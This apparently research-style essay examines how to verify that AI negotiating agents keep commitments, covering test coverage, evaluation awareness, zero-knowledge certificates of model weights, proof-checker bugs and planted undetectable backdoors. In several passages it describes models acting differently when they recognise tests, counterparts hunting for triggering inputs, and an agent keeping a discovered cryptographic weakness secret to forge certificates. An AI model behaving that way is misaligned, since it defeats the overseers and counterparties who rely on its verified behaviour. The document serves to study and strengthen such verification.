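Suppose the verifier took its test histories from negotiations in which nobody had accepted less than 40, and the policy failed on 0.1% of them. After the policy's first failure in real use, the history contains an acceptance below 40, which no test history did. That acceptance might make the network more likely to accept other low offers and, in the worst case, it would accept every one from then on. Over 200 low offers, the expected number of breaches would then be about 19, compared with 0.2 if failures were independent. As long as failures are rare, the expected number of breaches in the worst case grows with the square of the number of decisions.

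Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, observed a loop of this kind in a language model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the model saw the last ten. After every sentence of the model's written reasoning, Das and Dube measured which strategy it attributed to its opponent and which move it favored.

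Against tit-for-tat, the model misidentified its opponent's strategy at the end of almost half of the rounds. Once the model had defected, tit-for-tat defected in return, and mutual defections began to fill the record. The model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects, and it kept defecting. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. A test that used only histories of mutual cooperation would have missed this behavior.

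A verifier can include such effects by letting the policy play whole games and counting the games that contain a breach. The result depends on the opponents in those games, and real opponents may be less accommodating.

### A counterpart that looks for the exception

If a policy breaks its floor on one history in a million, random offers will almost never reveal it. But a counterpart that can run a copy of the policy needs only about a million random attempts, on average, to find a history that triggers the violation. It can then use that history in every negotiation, so the policy breaks its floor every time.

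The search can also be much faster than random sampling. With access to the weights, the counterpart can use the solvers that verifiers use, which return a violating input when they find one. Without the weights, it may still guess which inputs matter. For example, the bargaining policy accepts any offer when its urgency reading exceeds 2⅔, so a counterpart that can raise the reading above that level can get any offer accepted.

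Some policies fail at random, regardless of the history, so the counterpart can repeat a low offer until the policy accepts, without having to find a special input. If the policy fails on 0.1% of offers, a limit of 20 offers per negotiation keeps the counterpart's chance of success to 2%.

### Why past play is no evidence of a threat

Tit-for-tat and a policy that always cooperates produce the same record against an opponent who never defects. So by Bayes' rule, an observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should still think so after a million rounds.

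One of Das and Dube's games shows that a record of cooperation can tell us little about a model's later behavior. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds, as tit-for-tat would have, and then defected in the remaining 23.

Most real records contain some defections, but often too few to show how an agent responds to them. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, held seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between language models and classical strategies such as tit-for-tat. In one tournament, every match had a 75% chance of ending after each round. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made 194 decisions there, but its reported rates imply that only six came right after an opponent had exploited its cooperation. It retaliated in five of the six. At 95% confidence, one failure to retaliate in six is compatible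 with any failure rate from below 1% to 64%. No match continued after GPT-4o-mini had defected, so there are no data on what it would have done next.

The defections that occur are also a biased sample. If a threat deters most opponents, those who defect anyway may have misunderstood it, doubted it or made a mistake. The policy might treat them differently from an opponent who defects after careful calculation.

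Writing defections into the test histories fills the gap, but the policy may then be able to tell that they are not real.

### Behavior under test

Suppose a policy recognizes 90% of tests and always keeps its commitment in those tests. If its violation rate in real play is 1%, its rate in tests is 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate, not the 1% rate.

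IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions, so discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test may still leave many in which it recognized one.

A model that recognizes a test does not always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, and their beliefs about what a test was measuring helped explain the gap. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models but not for estimating exactly how often each would respect warnings in production.

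Tests could therefore make a threat look either weaker or stronger than it is. A policy that treats an invented defection as a test of kindness may forgive a defection that it would punish in real play, and one that treats it as a test of firmness may do the reverse. Someone might also have deliberately hidden an exception in the policy, which is a harder problem that depends on cryptography.

### How much language models vary

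Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments that gave an early measure of how retaliation depends on the opponents. The models are now outdated, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Each language model received the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the record of moves, and was told to maximize its total score. After each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The language models made almost 32,000 decisions.

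The table shows how often a model cooperated right after its opponent exploited its cooperation. Each such cooperation would violate a policy's commitment to punish every defection.

| Tournament | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending after each round | 15.5% | 3.4% | Did not play |
| 25% chance | 18.5% | 1.7% | Did not play |
| 75% chance | 16.7% | 0% | Did not play |
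| 10% chance, with a random player added back in every phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | Did not play |
| 10% chance, with mostly language models as players | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Between the first and last rows, GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled, although its instructions and the chance of ending were the same. The main change was in the opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the models' higher cooperation in the last tournament to the presence of other agents that can reciprocate and punish. The rate also averages over many histories, which may matter. A single defection after a long period of cooperation is a different input from the fifth defection in a row, and how often each occurs depends on who is playing. Whatever the reason, a violation rate of 15.5% in one tournament would have poorly predicted the rate in another. Each tournament ran only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller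 differences.

Later studies changed the prompt while keeping the game the same. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) tested open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters against four fixed opponents, two generous and two exploitative, in 50 games of 30 rounds each. It measured how much less often a model cooperates after an opponent exploits it than after mutual cooperation. For tit-for-tat, the difference is 100 percentage points. Models trained mainly to follow instructions tended not to retaliate, while reasoning models tended to favor short-term gains. A brief reminder to maximize the total payoff across all rounds made several of the reasoning models reciprocate more.

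*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of changes that were meant to leave the task as it was. A language model played ten rounds of a game against either a fixed strategy or a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. The prompt gave the model the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, which Ye and colleagues wrote as plain prose, as a descriptive bullet list and as a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose version and 23.0% with the bullet list.

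They also described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and presented past rounds as a table or a story. The next table shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
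|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

An earlier audit by the same group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), found that one change moved cooperation by 76 points in one model and 1 point in another. It concluded that researchers have to measure robustness separately for each claim and each model.

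The effect of the format also depended on the opponent. Switching GPT-5.2 from prose to the bullet list changed its cooperation by 27.1 points on average against four fixed strategies and by 75.2 points against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini also varied more against their own copies, while DeepSeek varied somewhat less. When both players react to each other, a small initial difference can affect the rest of the game, so tests against fixed opponents may greatly underestimate the effect of a prompt.

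These results do not show that GPT-5.2 would break a commitment to retaliate. Two tit-for-tat players always retaliate against a defection, but they cooperate in every move if both open with cooperation, in half of their moves if only one does, and in none if both open with defection. But the prompt determines how much evidence about retaliation a record contains. The 600 moves by copies of GPT-5.2 included about 11 defections with the prose persona and about 460 with the bullet list.

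An owner who wants a tested commitment to remain valid should treat the exact prompt as part of the policy and keep it unchanged. This is not enough if the agent also reads its counterpart's messages, because the counterpart writes part of the agent's input.

Repeating the same test does not detect this kind of sensitivity. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, where a model makes similar choices when researchers rerun the same prompt, from perturbation stability, where its choices stay similar when researchers change irrelevant details. A policy could retaliate in all 1,000 runs of one prompt and still fail to retaliate when the prompt describes the round in different words.

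*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both kinds of stability together on tasks that most people find easy. Its 544 questions form groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The gap may be smaller for a text-based negotiator, since 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

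### Comparing the tests with real use

If the verifier can collect histories from real use, it can check whether they resemble the tests. This is related to a problem in machine learning, where many algorithms are guaranteed to work only if their inputs follow a particular distribution. In testable learning, the algorithm either outputs a rule or rejects the data. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

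- Soundness: if it outputs a rule, the rule's loss exceeds the lowest loss in the class by at most ε, whatever distribution the inputs follow.
- Completeness: if the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, it does not reject.

A certificate for a commitment could work similarly and lapse when real histories look too different from the tests. Comparing them in every respect would be infeasible. Bun and colleagues note that even checking whether strings of n bits are uniformly random takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. A history of 200 rounds has 400 bits, so it would require about 10⁶⁰ samples.

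Their alternative is to look only for differences that matter. They choose a class F of distinguishers, functions that assign 0 or 1 to every input. The fooling distance between two distributions P and Q is

dist_F(P, Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f in F.

Here E_P[f] is the probability that f equals 1 on an input drawn from P, and "sup" means the largest difference that any distinguisher in F reaches or approaches. If F contains every possible function, this is the total variation distance, the standard measure, which takes many samples to test. If F is smaller, the distance excludes differences that no function in F can detect.

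The definition leads directly to a bound for commitments, though Bun and colleagues do not discuss them. Let v(x) be 1 if the policy breaks its commitment on history x and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is then E_ref[v] in the tests, where "ref" stands for the reference distribution, and E_use[v] in real use.

1. The rate in real use equals E_ref[v] + (E_use[v] − E_ref[v]).
2. If v is one of the distinguishers in F, the difference in parentheses is at most dist_F(use, ref), by definition.
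3. Therefore E_use[v] ≤ E_ref[v] + dist_F(use, ref).

If the agent's violation rate is 0.1% in the tests, and the distributions of situations in the tests and in real use are 1 percentage point apart, its violation rate in real use is at most 1.1%.

The bound depends on v being in F. Consider the bargaining policy that accepts any offer at high urgency:

| Type of history | Share in tests | Share in real use | Breaks the floor? |
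|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of 40 or more | 50% | 50% | No |
| Offer below 40, urgency at most 1 | 49.9% | 40% | No |
| Offer below 40, urgency of 3 | 0.1% | 10% | Yes |

If the only distinguisher is "the offer is below 40", both distributions give it a value of 50%, so the distance is 0 even though the violation rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. Adding the distinguisher "the offer is below 40 and the urgency is 3" increases the distance to 9.9 points. The bound is then 0.1% + 9.9% = 10%, which equals the actual violation rate.

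### How to measure the distance

The verifier can estimate the distance by training a classifier to separate test histories from real ones. Mix equal numbers of both, and label the real ones 1 and the test ones 0. A distinguisher f makes an error when it outputs 0 on a real history or 1 on a test history, so its error rate is

½(1 − E_use[f]) + ½E_ref[f] = ½ − ½(E_use[f] − E_ref[f]).

The class also contains the opposite of every distinguisher, so the lowest error rate is ½ − ½·dist_F(use, ref). A lowest error rate of 45% means a distance of 0.1, and 50% means a distance of 0. Bun and colleagues use this relation to turn any testable learner into a test of the fooling distance. A classifier without a testable learner's guarantee could fail to separate the histories even though a better one exists.

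The same relation shows why policies that recognize tests are a problem for this method. If a policy can correctly sort 90% of test histories and 90% of real ones, its sorting rule has an error rate of 10%, so the distance for any class that includes this rule is at least 80 points. That makes the bound useless. If the distance is small for a class that contains everything the policy could compute, the policy cannot behave very differently in tests than in real situations.

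For a class of VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples from real use are enough to distinguish a distance of 0 from one above ε. If F has to cover all networks of some design and d is a billion, this comes to on the order of 10 trillion samples for a tolerance of one percentage point. Bun and colleagues also give a bound, based on how well the class can fit random labels, that can be lower for particular reference distributions. If no distinguisher matches random labels on m histories much better than chance, about m samples suffice, plus a term of order 1/ε². They also show that if the class can still fit random labels on m histories well, every test needs at least on the order of √m samples.

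Even with enough samples, the computation may be infeasible. The efficient tests that Bun and colleagues derive from testable learning apply to simple classes, such as decision trees, and to convenient reference distributions, such as uniformly random bits. Their guarantee of acceptance also holds only if the two distributions are identical. If real use differs slightly and harmlessly from the tests, the verifier may reject a commitment that the policy keeps.

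### When the comparison is worth making

When a single policy's violations are easy to recognize, anyone who has samples from real use can run the policy on them and count the violations. Using the fooling distance instead takes more work and gives a weaker result, because it adds a second source of error to the rate measured in the tests.

Comparing the tests with real use is more useful when one set of samples has to cover many policies. Making this comparison for 1,000 policies at once, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, takes about 53,000 histories, less than three times the 18,400 needed for a single policy. The verifier must already know the policies' violation rates in the tests. A marketplace for AI agents could make the comparison once for all its members.

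It may also help when only a human appraiser can recognize a violation. If the verifier is confident that the appraiser's verdicts correspond to some function in F, the appraiser needs to judge only the test histories. The verifier then only has to check that no function in F separates these from the histories from real use.

Neither application solves the problem of threats. If only 1% of real histories end in a defection, a policy that never retaliates still satisfies a bound of 1.1% on the overall violation rate. To support a claim about retaliation, the verifier has to divide the bound by the share of histories that end in a defection, which is zero if the threat deters everyone.

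The comparison also covers only the period when the verifier collected its samples. A counterpart may wait until the certificate is issued and then start sending the one history on which the policy fails. Repeating the comparison every week would eventually detect the change, but by then the counterpart may already have made the single large deal it wanted.

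## What does a limit on the prover's computing power protect?

Even a perfect test is no use to a counterpart if the agent's owner tests one policy and runs another. The owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, but a counterpart that never sees the weights can't check them against the hash. A short cryptographic proof can show the counterpart that a particular reply came from the hashed weights. Such proofs are called arguments, which means they are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

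### A certificate for a policy

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed certificates of this kind for machine learning models in general. A zkSNARK is a proof that is short, requires no exchange of messages and keeps chosen data, here the weights, secret. For the floor of 40, a certificate would work like this:

1. The developer fixes the policy's weights W and publishes their digest H(W). It also rewrites the network's arithmetic as a circuit, from which a setup procedure produces a proving key and a verification key.
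2. The verifier draws test histories. It does this after the developer has published the digest, so that the developer cannot train the policy on them.
3. The policy replies to each history. For each history x and reply y, the developer proves that it knows weights with the digest H(W) and that the network with these weights answers x with y.
4. Anyone with the verification key can check the proofs and count the replies that break the floor.
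5. When the policy later answers a real offer, the developer proves in the same way that the answer came from weights with the digest H(W).

If every proof is valid, the policy that passed the tests is also the policy that acts. South and colleagues note that the proofs reveal the network's general design. The proofs are small. For a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set and the verification key took up less than 100 megabytes. A developer who wants to hide the individual replies can add another proof that reveals only the final score.

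The certificate does not show that the policy keeps its commitment on other inputs. The bargaining policy that accepts any offer once its urgency reading exceeds 2⅔ could pass the tests and get a valid certificate. If it then accepted an offer of 10 at an urgency of 3, the proof for that action would be valid too.

The proof also does not verify the input. The counterpart knows which offers it made, but the owner supplies the urgency reading. An owner who regrets its commitment could enter an urgency of 3 and truthfully prove that the certified policy accepted the offer.

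### What the proofs cost

Producing a full proof takes far more computation than the original inference because every elementary step requires cryptographic operations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. It cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 3,000 tests that support a violation rate of at most 0.1% would take one machine about a month. Proving the 300,000 tests for a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take more than eight years, though many machines could share the work.

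South and colleagues point out that the developer can send a reply at once and the proof later, since saving the data needed for the proof adds little overhead. The developer can also produce a proof only when someone challenges a reply. If counterparts challenge a random 5% of replies, an owner who runs a different policy for 60 decisions escapes detection with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But an owner who does so for a single large deal escapes 95% of the time, so a counterpart in such a deal should demand the proof before relying on the reply.

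Anchuri and colleagues reduce the cost by checking only a small part of the computation. The prover first records the value that each unit in the network produced. It commits to this record with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that fixes a long list but lets the prover reveal single entries. The verifier then follows a random path backward through the network:

1. It picks a random unit in the output layer and asks for that unit's value, the values of the units that feed into it and the weights on those connections.
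2. It recalculates the unit's value and rejects if the result differs from the record.
3. It picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats these steps until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

Checking isolated units instead of paths worked badly, because the discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers. In experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the path test caught every substituted model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge a consistent record failed. Proving took milliseconds instead of minutes.

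The guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers only provers that substitute a model whose behavior differs substantially from the original. A copy retrained to accept low offers in one rare situation might not count as substantially different, yet a dishonest bargainer would want just that kind of substitute. The prover also has to reveal some of the weights. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits, for services that answer many queries and for provers that face a penalty if caught.

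Another version uses two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree about a reply, the client finds out which is right in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the model's size.

### What a cheater would have to compute

A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, but there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit digests, so many settings must share a digest. The digest is binding only because nobody knows a feasible way to find two settings that share one. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two policies with the same digest, one that keeps the floor and one that breaks it, then test the first and run the second.

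The short proofs also rely on limited computing power, partly because of how developers remove the interaction. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier answers each of the prover's polynomials with a random number. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces this number with a hash of the prover's messages so far, so the prover can complete the exchange alone and publish it. The prover still has to choose a polynomial before it learns the hash, but if the hash is unfavorable, it can discard the attempt and try another polynomial without anyone knowing.

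In the earlier sum-check example, the cheater denies a violation and the field has 101 elements. The cheater can choose from 101 first polynomials that pass the verifier's first check, and all but one of them agree with the true polynomial at exactly one point. Against a live verifier, the cheater gets one attempt in this round and has about a 1% chance of success. With Fiat–Shamir, it can try all 101, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

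In a field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, a cheater needs on the order of 2⁶¹ attempts. A million machines that each make a billion attempts per second would finish in about 40 minutes. The same machines would need about 10¹⁶ years to make 2¹²⁸ attempts. A counterpart who accepts a noninteractive proof therefore relies on the prover having no more computing power than the designers assumed and knowing no shortcut.

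### Shortcuts and bugs

The calculation for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as completely random. Real hash functions are fixed programs, and cryptographers have long known of protocols that become unsound when they use one. Those protocols were all contrived until *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presented attacks that it describes as practical. Roughly, the cheater designs a program that itself uses the hash function, then proves a claim about that program's output. The hash values then no longer act as independent random challenges.

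A policy's developer also designs the program, so a counterpart has some reason to worry. The blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the new cases as still highly contrived and unlikely to lead to attacks on real systems. A counterpart could also keep the proof interactive and send its own random numbers.

Other proof systems have relied on a popular mathematical conjecture that turned out to be false. In these systems, the prover encodes the record of its computation as the values of a polynomial at many points (a Reed–Solomon code). The verifier checks a few positions to see whether the values are close to those of a genuine polynomial. If half of the values are redundant, the conjecture implies that each check misses a cheater about half of the time, so 100 checks reduce the error to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A weaker but proven bound allows a miss about 71% of the time, so the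 verifier needs 200 checks for the same error.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of the conjecture, and the security firm zkSecurity lists two other papers that refute it. The proof systems are still usable, because designers can add more looks and accept longer proofs. But a proof that used the smaller number of looks may be easier to forge than its designer calculated. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys what remains unknown about these codes.

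A cheater may not need a mathematical shortcut if the program that checks the proof has a bug. When a developer uses Lean, or a similar language, Rocq, to formally prove that a policy keeps its floor on every input, the counterpart has to trust the kernel, the part of the software that checks each step. Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in such software and found seven ways to make Rocq accept a proof of a false statement. Any one of them would let a cheater prove "this policy never accepts less than 40" even if it does, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

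Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers, exposed another. The developers released a fix one hour after receiving a minimal example, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

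A second, independent checker helps, but one proof may still fool both checkers. The checker nanoda did not have the bug that the disproof exploited, but Lean reports that Kumar also showed how one proof can exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. In August, nanoda accepted a false proof based on a different kernel bug, although Lean believes that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. OpenAI's internal models generated one of the exploits for that bug.

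Assumptions about computing power give no protection here, since a cheater who knows of a bug can exploit it on an ordinary laptop.

### Why the digest has to last longer than the proofs

Suppose a developer certifies a policy in 2026, the commitment runs until 2036, and in 2031 someone learns how to forge proofs in the certificate's proof system. The test results from 2026 remain good evidence if a public record shows when the developer submitted the proofs, because nobody could have forged them at the time. For actions after 2031, the developer can switch to a different proof system.

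A break in the digest would do more damage. If in 2031 the owner could find other weights with the same digest, it could run a different policy for the remaining five years, and every new proof would still be valid.

| Part of the certificate | What a cheater would have to do | How long this must remain infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a test result | Prove a reply that the policy did not give | Until the developer has submitted the proof |
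| Proof of an action | Prove an action that the policy did not choose | Until the developer has submitted the proof for that action |
| Digest of the weights | Find different weights with the same digest | Until the commitment ends |

How hard it is to defeat the digest depends on when the owner starts. Before publication, the owner can look for any two policies that share a digest, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts with an ideal 256-bit hash. After publication, the owner has to find another policy that matches the published digest, which takes about 2²⁵⁶. A new method that makes only the first task easier would therefore not endanger digests that were already published, unless an owner knew the method before publishing.

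An owner can also renew an aging digest. While the old hash function is still secure, the owner publishes a second digest made with a newer function and proves that both belong to the same weights. Publishing two digests from unrelated hash functions at the start is even safer, because a cheater would have to match both with the same set of weights. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review new attacks, gives similar advice for encryption and digital signatures in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that each scheme is quick to replace.

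### When the prover is an advanced AI

People trust a cryptographic scheme largely because experts have tried and failed to break it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found attacks that experts had missed. One was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model reduced the expected effort to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standardization process the day after the announcement, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

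Certificates rely on hash functions, not on HAWK. Anthropic reported less than tenfold improvements in attacks on two hash functions, the old standard SHA-1 and Poseidon, which cryptographers designed for use inside proofs of this kind. A certificate with a wide security margin would withstand even a much larger improvement. If attacks on a certificate designed to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps improved by a factor of 67 million, they would still take 2¹⁰² steps, and the million machines from the earlier example would need more than 100 million years.

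In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US cryptographic standards, one for encryption keys and one for digital signatures, rely on such problems. CIRG estimated that breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The algorithm matters because the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected. Proof systems that use only hash functions are unaffected. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake, who saw the result as vindicating designs based on hashes alone.

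AI has also refuted assumptions that computer scientists had used for decades. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents faster algorithms for two basic problems, starting from a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The first problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had assumed the time must grow essentially as n², but the new exponent is 1.9992. The second is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and its exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

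Certificates do not rest on these two assumptions. Cryptography needs problems for which the cheater's work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, and the problems behind both assumptions were always solvable in polynomial time. The improvement is also tiny. Ignoring constant factors, it would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to cryptography. It holds that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm only does an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. CIRG mentions attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation and are only slightly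 faster than exponential.

None of these results would let an agent forge a certificate today. But they make human experts' failure to find an attack weaker evidence that none exists, especially if the prover is a better mathematician than those experts. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before it published the result, but an agent that found a weakness in the hash function behind its own digest would gain by keeping it secret. The claim that the prover cannot forge a certificate would then depend on what the prover privately knows, which the counterpart cannot check.

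A counterpart can rely less on such claims by using an interactive proof that is sound against every prover, such as sum-check in which the counterpart sends the random numbers. It can also ask the owner to deposit the full weights with a third party that both sides trust, instead of relying on a digest. Both options are less convenient than a short proof that anyone can check at any time.

AI can also help the verifier's side. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced an open competition in which people use AI agents to improve the proven soundness bound for a Reed–Solomon problem, with Lean checking each result. Without a formal proof, checking a result can take longer than finding it. Claude Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of the encryption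 standard AES, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Exceptions that no efficient inspection finds

The verifier's computing power is limited too. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three coauthors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant exceptions in some kinds of neural networks and no efficient inspection will find them, even with access to the weights. A digest does not protect against this, because it fixes the exception in place along with the rest of the policy.

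A valid proof that covers every input rules out hidden exceptions. If a policy accepts 30 on even one history in the specified input space, the statement "this policy never accepts less than 40" is false, and no one can prove it in a sound proof system, however well the developer hid the exception. The counterpart doesn't need to search for exceptions and can reject any policy that comes without a proof.

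Honest agents then have the difficult task of producing the proof. Suppose an efficient program could take the weights of any honest network of the kind in the 2022 result and prove that the network keeps the floor. Anyone could run this program on a suspicious network. It would produce a proof if the network was honest, and no proof if the network contained an exception that breaks the floor. The program would therefore detect planted exceptions efficiently, which the result rules out.

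So an honest developer cannot count on training such a network first and finding a proof afterward, and has to plan for the proof from the start. For example, it could use a network small enough for existing solvers, or follow the network with a few lines of code that block every acceptance below 40. In the second case, the proof only has to cover those lines and their control over the final action, whatever the network contains.

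### Is reading a network easier than hiding something in it?

Many agents will have no proof that covers every input, so their counterparts may have to judge their intentions by examining their networks. Contributors to an AI safety forum have disagreed about how well this would work. One commenter thought it at least somewhat likely that an advanced AI could verify another large network's commitment by examining it, because scrutinizing a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. The commenter added that the examiner might not need to know much about how the network was trained. Checking the network's behavior could be enough if the agent had bound itself to use that network, and a published digest and proofs of inference would bind it in this way.

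The essay that the commenter was answering is more pessimistic. It argues that AI systems with different histories and skills will have different blind spots, so one system may be able to hide its intentions in another's blind spots. Its example of how hard reading can be is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections between the worm's 302 neurons but still cannot explain most of its behavior. The commenter questioned this example, believing that biologists know which neurons connect but not how strongly, and so cannot run the worm's network. By contrast, a verifier with a policy's weights can run the policy on any history.

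That objection seems right, but someone who can run a policy still has to know which history to try. The 2022 result shows that a developer can deliberately plant an exception in a suitable network that an examiner limited to efficient computation cannot find. It does not apply to intentions that emerge in training without anyone trying to conceal them, so the optimistic commenter may be correct about those. Planted exceptions also stay hidden only as long as the cryptographic assumptions behind them hold. An AI that broke those assumptions might be able to forge certificates, but it might also find exceptions that every earlier inspection had missed.

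## What if the situations and terms cannot be listed in advance?

A proof that a policy keeps its floor on every input rules out hidden exceptions only within the specified input space. An agent that reads ordinary messages will meet situations its developer never listed, and counterparts will do things that the words "offer" and "defection" do not clearly cover. Contract writers have long had the same problem.

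### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call a contract incomplete if it does not specify the intended behavior in every contingency. They argue that human contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. They see a parallel in AI, where the reward function a designer writes differs from what people value. Human contracts still work because people interpret them using outside structures, such as law and social norms, to fill the gaps. A solver checks only the formula it receives, without these structures to fill in what the formula omits.

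*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats a contract as a constraint that the parties' policies must satisfy with probability at least 1 − ε. In this framework, a contract can be incomplete because many different policies satisfy it. This is harmless for the floor of 40, which deliberately leaves open how the agent responds to an offer of 50. A more serious problem arises if an unforeseen situation makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. For example, if the agent has also promised to reach a deal within 20 offers and the counterpart never offers 40 or more, the agent has to break one of its promises, and neither promise specifies which one.

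Current language models are poor at anticipating such cases. Sajja and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out while prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied at random. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings agreed on a contract that benefited both sides. The models did not add clauses for contingencies unless prompted to. They also broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. Instructions or incentives against breaking contracts reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models earned significantly less.

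### Messages that nobody listed

The proof of the floor covers every history of up to 20 offers in whole units. If the agent reads text instead, a counterpart could write "39.5 units", "40 units, less a handling fee" or "your owner now accepts 30". The proof covers none of these messages, so the policy could accept all three without contradicting it.

The developer could define the input space as all texts of up to 50 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This set is precisely defined, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it contains about 10²⁵⁰ texts. Someone would also have to decide which of them count as offers below 40.

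It is much easier to restrict which messages reach the agent. The harness could pass on a message only if it is a whole number from 0 to 100. If the policy's response depends only on the current offer, a verifier then has 101 cases to check, and the floor holds for any message a counterpart could send. However, the agent loses deals that do not fit the format. For example, it might prefer 35 units now and 10 next month to 40 now, but the harness would reject that offer.

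Retaliation has no equally safe default. If the harness cannot determine whether the other player defected, defecting may punish a cooperator, while cooperating may let a defector go unpunished. The owner can restrict the threat to a game in which the other player has only two buttons, but then the threat does not deter anything the other player does outside the game.

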